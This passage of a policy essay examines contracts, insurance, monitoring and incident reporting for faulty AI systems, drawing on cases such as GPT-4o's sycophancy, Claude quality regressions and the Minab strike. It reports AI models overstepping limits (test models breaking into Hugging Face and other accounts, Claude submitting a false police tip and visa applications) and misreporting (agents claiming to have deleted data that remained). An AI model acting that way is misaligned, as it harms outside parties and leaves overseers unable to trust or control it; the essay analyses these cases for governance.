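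The 72-hour notice requirement probably would not have applied, because it covers material violations of the clause, and closing a valid claim does not obviously violate a clause about safeguarding data. The March and June drafts also required 72-hour notice of security incidents, as defined in a federal cybersecurity law. That definition covers events that endanger information or systems without lawful authority, or that violate the law or security policies, but the agent had permission to close files. The Coalition criticized the June draft for not defining AI incidents separately from cybersecurity incidents. It wanted the definition to reduce paperwork, but agencies have just as much reason to want one.

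A provision in GSA's March draft fits the case much better. It would have required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a successor model alongside the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency would then have had time to retest before the switch. But the draft let the parties revise this paragraph in individual orders, so a hurried official could have negotiated it away. An agency that wants parallel access should write it into its own order and name the files it will test.

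The final clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. In the March draft, the contractor also had to supply the tools for running these tests on the system in use, and the government could keep its test items secret. The draft allowed the government to share its results but didn't require it to, so a supplier might never see the failures it would need to correct.

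The government may also suspend use of the model at any time without having to show that it performs badly, but this helps only an agency that can still process claims by hand.

The drafts treated an AI system's logs, except for purely technical measurements, as government data. They required the contractor to delete that data when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. An agency with a possible latent-defect claim should therefore export its logs before the contract expires. The March draft required tools for exporting them. The contractor also had to keep evidence from a security incident for at least 90 days, but that duty would not have covered an anomaly that nobody classified as an incident.

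The drafts prohibited contractors from using feedback that contained government data to improve their systems, except to perform the contract itself. The Coalition pointed out that a contractor whose monitoring had found a defect in one agency's product might not be allowed to use that information to repair the commercial version. Privacy is a good reason to keep claimants' letters out of training data, but it hardly justifies stopping a developer from learning that its model mistakes illegible documents for missing ones, since that fact identifies nobody. The final definition of government data excludes more of the technical information that a system generates, which may ease the problem.

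The clause makes the contractor liable for reasonable decommissioning costs, the expense of removing the system, after the government terminates the contract for cause. On a $300,000 order, the 25% cap would limit this to $75,000. Decommissioning costs don't include staff overtime for reopening 1,200 claims or the missed benefits, so the agency still needs a performance warranty for those losses. The clause overrides commercial terms that conflict with it, but it is far from clear that an ordinary liability cap conflicts, so the agency should negotiate the cap separately.

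### Who controls a model the government relies on

The March draft also required suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the AI from refusing a request because of its maker's discretionary policies, but did not require anyone to retrain a model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects this language to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

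Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military under terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the designation. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute.

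The two sides disagreed first about who should decide how the models are used. The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the commanders under them answer for military decisions, within laws passed by Congress, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can infer from scattered data. Anthropic's argument about reliability is a claim about anomalous behavior. A developer that knows its product fails at some task has a recognized duty to warn about it, and refusing to sell the product for that task goes a step beyond warning.

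Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation if it believed the military was crossing the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so once the model was running on the military's systems.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, addresses this second disagreement. It requires that no vendor be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the government relies on without federal knowledge and approval. This goes much further than GSA's clause, under which a supplier can change a model and report the damage within a week. A 60-day retirement notice would not satisfy it either, because the government would know about the retirement but would not have approved it. Read literally, the memorandum concerns what a vendor is able to do, so a promise not to interfere may not be enough. The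 surest way to comply is to run a fixed copy on computers the government controls.

The case for such a rule is strong where people depend on the system from minute to minute. A unit that has planned an operation around a model needs the same model the next morning. The rule would also have blocked the silent update in the benefits case, or at least made an official consider it. It applies whatever the vendor's motive, so it covers a routine upgrade or a supplier's bankruptcy as well as a political disagreement.

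The argument against requiring approval is that the developer is often the first to learn of a fault or a new kind of prompt injection, and the government's copy stays exposed until an official approves the fix. That official may also have only the developer's own summary to judge it by, and approval without testing does little except delay the fix.

A contract can settle what a model may be used for separately from who controls it after delivery. A supplier can refuse to sell a model for autonomous weapons without keeping the power to switch it off, and a government can insist on approving updates without demanding that every model perform every lawful task. The government has the better claim to decide on updates, provided that the developer must disclose what it knows. Because the government makes that decision, it should be responsible for the harm a correction would have prevented if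 officials reject or delay the correction after a clear warning. If the developer knew of a fault and did not disclose it, the government's approval of the version containing it should not protect the developer.

### Insurance

Companies that cannot shift a loss by contract may try to insure it, but ordinary business policies have become less dependable for this. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It would remove coverage for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, which could include a mistake by an employee who had only consulted a chatbot.

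Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because customers who use the same model can all file claims at once, and there are few past claims to estimate the risk from.

Other insurers sell specialized cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla began to offer policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses a model, and the policy then covers certain losses if performance drops well below the assessed level. Losses might qualify if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not if it had always been 85%.

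This comes close to insuring anomalies themselves, because the policy depends on a departure from expected behavior. How the insurer measures that behavior therefore matters a great deal. If the insurer had tested the benefits agent on clean scans, repeating the test after the update would have shown no drop in performance.

Whether insurance makes anyone more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. The supplier in the warranty example can halve a 20% chance of a $250,000 failure by spending $12,500 on tests. If it is fully insured, the $25,000 reduction in expected losses goes to the insurer, so the supplier has no incentive to test when everybody is charged the same premium. An insurer that can verify the tests could lower the premium by, say, $18,000, which would leave both companies better off. If it can't verify them, it can make the supplier pay the first part of every loss.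 That deductible would have to exceed $125,000, half of the loss, before the tests saved the supplier more than they cost.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to make precautions visible by combining insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. No public claims record is long enough to show whether audited companies have fewer failures, or whether their insurance discounts match the difference.

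Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent, and its record is mixed. In 2020, the researchers Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore judged it a weak way to govern security and said insurers did little to reward better precautions. After heavy ransomware losses, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. They could do this because they had seen which weakness was costing them money and could easily check for it. AI insurers would need similar evidence, starting with reliable counts of how often agents fail at ordinary work.

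## Detecting anomalies once the system is in use

Insurers can get such counts only from systems in daily use, and neither the developer nor the deploying organization can produce them alone. The developer sees what its model did for thousands of customers but seldom knows what the right answer was. The deploying organization can usually work that out, but only for its own cases.

### What each party can see

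Suppose a model mishandles one task in 50,000. An agency that runs 5,000 tasks a month can expect one such failure every ten months, and it will look like an isolated error. A developer whose model carries out 10 million tasks a month can expect about 200 such failures a month, enough to show a pattern.

The developer doesn't know which 200 tasks failed. Suppose it screens the traffic with software that catches every failure but also flags one good task in a thousand. The 200 failures are then mixed with about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers have to open about 50 flagged tasks to find one failure. They may not recognize it, because a wrongly closed claim looks much like a correctly closed one to someone who doesn't know the benefit rules.

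The agency can see local faults more easily than the developer can. In the benefits case, the agency had 1,200 wrongful closures in three weeks, or 80 per working day. Those closures would make up about one in 6,000 of the tasks the developer handled in that period, far too few to change its averages.

An integrator can fill part of the gap by collecting reports from the agencies that use its product. Twenty agencies would together see the one-in-50,000 failure about twice a month, so the integrator might recognize it within a few months. It would have to ask for reports of single odd cases, because busy offices rarely send them unprompted.

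### Who noticed first, and how long it took

OpenAI recognized the flattery in its GPT-4o update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. They changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

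OpenAI had also received a warning before the launch from some of its expert testers, who said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery, and approval ratings are unlikely to reveal a fault that pleases people. The benefits agency had the same problem, since its managers were delighted with the shrinking backlog.

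Less conspicuous faults take longer to find. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), some requests went to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration corrupted outputs (causing the stray Thai characters), and an error in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault from August 5 to September 4. In its worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained first, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

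The faults were hard to recognize partly because customers' experiences differed so much that they could reasonably have disagreed about whether anything was wrong. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's technical account, reports that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Among customers using the same models through Google's cloud, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

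Something similar happened to Claude Code the following spring, after Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. It told users, but reversed the change on April 7 after they objected to the results.
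- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with no record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to write less. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

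Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the faults. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the second fault in most of their sessions. The company now has more of its staff use the public version.

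Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, a post on a personal blog, reports that an AI director at the chipmaker AMD published an audit of 6,852 sessions on April 2, 21 days before Anthropic publicly confirmed the faults. Anthropic had already dealt with the first two changes by April 10. Still, the audit is good evidence that a customer with thousands of logged sessions can find a fault that the developer's own tests have missed.

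A case from before today's language models shows how long a fault can last when nobody compares a system's outputs with what happened. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, despite little independent evidence about its accuracy. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital system in 2018 and 2019.

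When the Michigan team compared patients with sepsis to patients without it, Epic's model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic's own figures were 76% to 83%, and chance would give 50%. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

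Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which customers were supposed to do. Different definitions of sepsis may also explain part of the gap. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That should make the scores more accurate, but it also leaves each hospital to validate the model, and small hospitals don't have the specialists that Michigan had for this work.

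| Case | First to notice | Time to a correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users and OpenAI's staff | About five days from the start of the release |
| Claude, 2025 | Users | About 30 days for the longest-lasting fault |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days for the three changes |
| Epic's sepsis model | Researchers at a customer | More than a year after they published |

The table includes only faults that became public, so it leaves out those a developer caught before customers saw them and those nobody has found yet.

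### Missing records and misplaced blame

Customers often have good reasons to keep their data from the developer, and some arrange for it to store nothing. Even when the developer does store conversations, its privacy rules may keep engineers from reading them. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its controls in 2025 kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback. An agency that forbids storage therefore has to keep its own records and be willing to send the developer a failed case with names removed.

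People also blame themselves when a system's output gets worse. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes users who assumed in the spring of 2026 that they were causing the problem. Others were sure they weren't, and Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. A caseworker is even less likely than a programmer to suspect a model update, especially if nobody has announced one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that a drop in quality is harder to see in automated work, where no one is reading each answer.

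### The Minab strike

The developer may see nothing on a classified network. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk.

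The US command in the region was using Maven Smart System, targeting software built by Palantir that runs Claude among other AI tools. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Next Web reports that Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists generative AI and computer vision among Maven's six basic capabilities. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. Even if it did, the recommendation may not have come from Claude.

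Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company has no access and does not know exactly how the military used its models. He also said he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web objects that he can't know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how the military used the models, which seems right. A developer can know what rule its customer agreed to, but checking whether anyone followed it in a particular case requires the records.

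**Palantir** says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike on an Iranian school, which lawmakers had demanded in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people, and former military leaders said a fixed site like this would probably have come from a target list compiled over decades. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the target database. By September,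 officials involved in the internal review were naming overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and staffing cuts, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

The March and September accounts may both be true. If the database listed the school as a naval facility and Maven passed that on, the software may have worked as specified, in which case its behavior was not anomalous. It could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people can review at once, and Semafor reports that they would have looked over targets a day or two ahead. But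 analysts cited by Dataconomy think Maven's speed leaves little time for thorough verification, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude could dilute human judgment. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the records of what the system displayed and how long people looked at it.

A developer that wants to know more may also find it awkward to ask, and developers that expect their questions to be read as objections will ask fewer of them. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir about an earlier raid, and that a Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon about the exchange. Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or raised concerns with industry partners outside routine technical conversations.

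On such networks, the military has to do the monitoring that a developer would otherwise handle. The developer can supply test files and descriptions of known faults, and cleared engineers can send back failure counts that reveal nothing about operations. Monitoring matters even more when the military runs its own frozen copy of the model. Since only the military can preserve the evidence, it should bear the consequences if the evidence is missing.

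### A workable division of the monitoring

Where the parties can share information, each can do the part that its access makes cheapest.

| Task | Who should do it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The integrator builds them and the agency stores them | Storage, and more private data to protect |
| Baseline tests | The integrator runs them on the agency's files | Usage fees and regular new files |
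| Alarms on results | The agency | Staff time spent on false alarms |
| Alarms across customers | The developer | Screening software and some retained data |
| Sampling by people | The agency | About 100 hours a year for five cases a day |
| Alerts to all customers | The developer, through integrators | Embarrassment, and possibly claims |

Logs should record the model version, the instructions, each tool call and the state of the files afterwards. The agent's own account is not enough. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agents sometimes reported that they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible. The integrator can build these logs most easily because it wrote the connections between the model and the agency's records. The agency should keep a copy at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

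**Baseline tests** run the same files through the live system every night, so a change in the results points to a change in the system. A few unreadable documents among the nightly files would probably have exposed the fault in the benefits case on the first night. As with acceptance tests, the agency has to add examples whenever its incoming work changes.

The agency can use a very simple alarm. Suppose the benefits agent normally closed 40 claims a day, but after the update it closed 120, 80 of them wrongly. An alarm set at 60 closures a day would have gone off on the first day, when 80 claimants had lost their benefits rather than 1,200. If daily closures varied only by chance, this alarm would go off by mistake about once every two years. Holidays and deadlines make real caseloads vary more, so the agency would have to set the threshold from its own history.

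The developer can watch for changes that no single customer would notice, sometimes without storing the content. For example, it could count how often agents hand a case to a person. In the benefits case, that count would have fallen after the update, but the developer had wanted fewer interruptions, so it would have needed to ask a few integrators whether the missing handovers had been necessary.

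**Sampling by people** catches problems that nobody thought to count. A caseworker who spent five minutes checking each of five randomly chosen closures a day would have had a better than 99% chance of finding a wrongful one on the first day after the update. This would have taken 25 minutes a day, while the sign-off that the agency abandoned would have taken more than three hours at the normal 40 closures. But if only one closure in a hundred were wrong, a caseworker checking five a day would need about 60 working days to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling also finds mistakes only after they happen, which is tolerable for a claim that the agency can reopen, but not for a missile strike.

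De Chiara and colleagues found that making the agency liable helps only if it leads to this kind of checking. A contract can also encourage the checking directly by making the agency's remedies depend on whether it keeps logs and takes samples. If the agency finds an anomaly in those samples, the contract should not reduce its remedies as a result.

Alerting customers to faults is the developer's job because only the developer knows who uses the affected version. Anthropic's notice of September 9, 2025, listed the affected models and the dates of two faults, so a customer could search its records from those dates. But the notice came five weeks after the first fault began, and both had already been repaired. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations, which would at least tell people when to start looking for problems.

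An earlier, provisional warning would be more useful to an agency whose agent is closing claims that day. It would sometimes be wrong, and customers who receive too many false warnings will stop reading them. A reasonable compromise is to warn customers once several have reported the same symptom, and to include a test file that each can run. The integrator has to pass the warning on and say which of its products run the affected version.

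## Reporting an anomaly: who tells whom, and how fast

Noticing an anomaly at one organization protects other customers only if someone reports it. Whoever notices the anomaly often gains nothing by reporting it, so several older industries require reporting, with separate duties for the maker of a product and the organization that uses it. AI laws so far put most of the reporting duty on developers.

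### Separate duties in medicine, aviation and defense

A US manufacturer of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If an AI tool for reading scans began to miss tumors but a radiologist caught every one, the hospital could lawfully tell no one, and the manufacturer might not learn of the problem in order to report it.

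US airlines must report certain failures, and any others that may endanger a flight, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They don't have to tell the manufacturer, although European airlines do. Manufacturers must also report defects that have caused events such as fires. A well-designed exception excuses a manufacturer from reporting a failure that it knows somebody else has reported to the FAA. Assuming that the airline has probably reported it is not enough.

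The manufacturer's deadline is only 24 hours, but it starts when the manufacturer determines that it has a reportable defect. In 2017, Boeing engineers found that a cockpit alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The alert should have warned pilots when two sensors disagreed about the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. This was an anomaly in the strict sense, because the software's requirements called for the alert to work. Boeing, which knew about the fault, also decided whether it was serious enough to report. It judged that the fault did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. It told the FAA and the airlines only after a Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018. Indonesian investigators later listed the missing alert among the contributing factors.

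A standard Pentagon clause on potential safety issues gives the supplier less discretion. It covers parts whose failure could kill people or destroy a weapon system, along with other components of military systems. The contractor must notify the contracting officials once it has credible information about a fault that could have such effects, even if its investigation has barely begun. A subcontractor must tell both the company above it and the officials, if it knows who they are, so a developer that supplies the ministry through an integrator could not meet the duty by telling only the integrator. Giving notice neither admits responsibility nor releases the supplier from liability. The clause places no duty on the military units that use the equipment, which report failures under internal rules.

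### What the AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the medical model. Article 26 requires an organization that deploys a high-risk system to monitor it. If the organization identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the system's provider and then the authorities. If it has reason to think even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell both and stop using the system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze information about how the system performs throughout its life, including information from deploying organizations. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority.

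Decisions about public benefits are a high-risk use, so the benefits agency would have to report a serious incident to the integrator and the authority. But a serious incident means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Closing 1,200 valid claims would probably qualify only as the last of these, and a caseworker can't be expected to decide that in an afternoon. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 helps a little because it includes indirect harm, for example when a doctor relies on a system's mistaken analysis. None of the three articles requires the integrator to tell the developer of the underlying model, the only company that can retrain it.

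These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover military systems. Providers of the most powerful models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

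California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrow and includes loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. Developers must report a model that deceives them only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline and has had similar definitions since it was amended in early 2026.

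| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | Possible role in a death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | FDA |
| US medical devices | Hospital | Possible role in a death or serious injury | 10 working days | Deaths: FDA and manufacturer. Injuries: manufacturer |
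| US aviation | Manufacturer | A defect that caused a listed event, such as a fire | 24 hours after determining this | FAA |
| US aviation | Airline | A listed failure, or any that may endanger flight | 96 hours after the reporting day | FAA |
| US defense clause | Contractor and subcontractors | Credible information about a fault that could affect safety | 72 hours; details within 5 working days | Contracting officials; subcontractors also tell the company above them |
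| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deploying organization | Serious incident | Immediately | Provider, then authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable public safety authority |
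| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | State financial regulator's AI office |

Once the EU rules apply, the deploying organization must tell both the provider and the authorities. The California and New York laws don't require it to tell the developer or the authorities, though Californians may report to the state office.

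Most of these deadlines suit events that have already ended. At 80 wrongful closures per working day, if an agency took ten working days to report the problem, as a hospital may, another 800 people would lose their benefits before the integrator heard about it. Only the EU's "immediately" and perhaps the 24-hour limits are fast enough for harm that is still going on.

### How much goes unreported

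Congress extended mandatory device reporting to hospitals in 1990, partly because voluntary reporting had failed. Four years earlier, GAO had found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. The requirement did not end underreporting. When the FDA inspected 17 hospitals in December 2015, it found that some had not reported deaths or serious injuries as the law required, and concluded that these hospitals were not unusual.

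Manufacturers file far more reports than hospitals do, but often file them late. A 2025 *BMJ* study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and 9% took more than six months.

Doctors report few of the side effects they see. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reactions and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Air Force mechanics reported a larger share of failures, filing the required forms for an estimated 15% to 20%.

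The most useful evidence on why staff don't report problems comes from the inspector general of the US health department, who in 2012 traced cases of harm to hospital patients back through the hospitals' own reporting systems. Staff had not reported 86% of the cases, in most instances because they didn't think the event was one they had to report. Fear and embarrassment may explain some of the underreporting, but legal protection won't get staff to report events they don't recognize as reportable. For the same reason, it probably won't get a caseworker to report one oddly closed claim.

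Developers can sometimes detect a fault even when users report few of the failures. If a model fails 200 times a month across all its customers and users report 6% of the failures, the developer gets 12 reports, which may be enough to see a pattern. But the developer can't estimate from those reports how common the fault is, and an agency whose failures aren't among the 12 will appear to have no problem.

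### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. OpenAI was both the developer and the organization running the models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and OpenAI's on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission.

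Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9 to 13. Hugging Face detected it with its own monitoring and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had also informed law enforcement, and it promised to contact any partners or customers whose data was affected. It did not know whose model was responsible.

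OpenAI's security team had meanwhile found suspicious activity on its own side. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked because the attacker had used them. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the cause. A week later, it added that they had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. It was notifying those services' owners directly. It published its technical report on August 26.

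Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a delay of roughly ten days in telling Hugging Face. If Willison's account is right, OpenAI did not know for most of that time, so the delay is weak evidence of concealment. It more strongly suggests that the June alert reached people who had no reason to look for a victim.

None of the AI rules in the table required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face anything. Nobody was hurt, and Axios' *Scoop* reports that the state laws don't cover the incident. The EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the reports go to regulators, not to the victim. OpenAI also told a software vendor about a security flaw in its package that OpenAI's models had exploited. Software companies have had customs for such notices for decades, but there is no equivalent yet for telling an outside organization that one's model has been in its systems.

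Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but hadn't identified the attacker, and OpenAI had records of strange behavior that it hadn't linked to a victim. If both had notified the same office early, someone might have matched the dates and credentials before July 21.

### The fake police tip

The Philadelphia police could not have worked out what had happened when an Anthropic model contacted them. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the department's page about unsolved murders and wrote that it might have seen someone matching a description. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The department's system marked the tip as spam,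 and it never reached homicide investigators.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was made. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published a report on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started at discovery would have cut six days from the 81-day delay in telling the police.

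The review found other cases. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that on October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them. No statute in the table set a deadline for telling the police or the State Department.

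It can also be unclear who was responsible for monitoring. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations from within, or while interacting with, the test environments of an outside company, Irregular. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, which Anthropic's earlier reply had not answered. It also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. In a comparable case, the organization using the model made the disclosure. The Office of Rep. Casar noted that the UK AI Security Institute revealed on August 4 what Mythos 5 had done during its hacking exercise.

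### Washington's response

On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who oversee AI policy, told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders wrote that this was "not optional". They told Anthropic to inform the public as well as the organizations involved, and to repair the harm to those its models had affected.

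The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 was voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The administration's separate framework for examining advanced models before release had no process for public incident reports. According to Axios, officials showed companies the final text at a meeting in early August but would not let them photograph it, so some of the firms have been working largely from memory.

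The Force's notice does not define an incident, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether the Force expects a report about every wrong form or only about incidents like Hugging Face. Nor has anyone specified when "immediately" starts. Curi and colleagues found nothing in the notice about enforcement or penalties. The notice addresses AI companies, so an agency or bank that discovers an anomaly in a product it bought has no new duty to report it.

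Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give NIST a year to set up a system through which companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could report confirmed or suspected AI incidents. NIST would link reports of the same incident under one identifier, look for causes in the AI system, its deployment and the way people operated it, and publish selected cases in a public database. The single identifier matters most for divided responsibility, because it would let officials combine a developer's partial account of an incident with a victim's.

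All reporting under the bill would be voluntary. A safety incident is an event that materially increases the risk of endangering life, health, property or the environment. It is unclear whether unpaid benefits count as property. Before publishing a safety incident, NIST would have to consult the developer or provider but not the deploying organization, which may know more about what went wrong. An agency could still report an incident without its supplier's agreement, unless its contract forbade that.

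### Why parties stay silent

A company's report of an anomaly can become evidence against it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That admission is useful to other developers, but also to a plaintiff. In the week OpenAI published the report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. ABC News reports that the incident has also led to a lawsuit. OpenAI published despite the legal risk, but the breach was already public. A company whose anomaly is still secret has more to lose by describing it. Stanciuc describes uncertainty over whether a model's builder or its user is to blame, and this further discourages reporting because the first to speak may look like the one at fault.

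Contracts can also penalize an integrator for admitting a fault. It may owe repairs under its warranty, and the government could suspend use of its product under the GSA clause. The agency has reasons to keep quiet too. If it tells the integrator that 1,200 closures were wrong, it creates a record that claimants can use in their appeals. The integrator may also respond that the agency's blurred photographs caused the errors.

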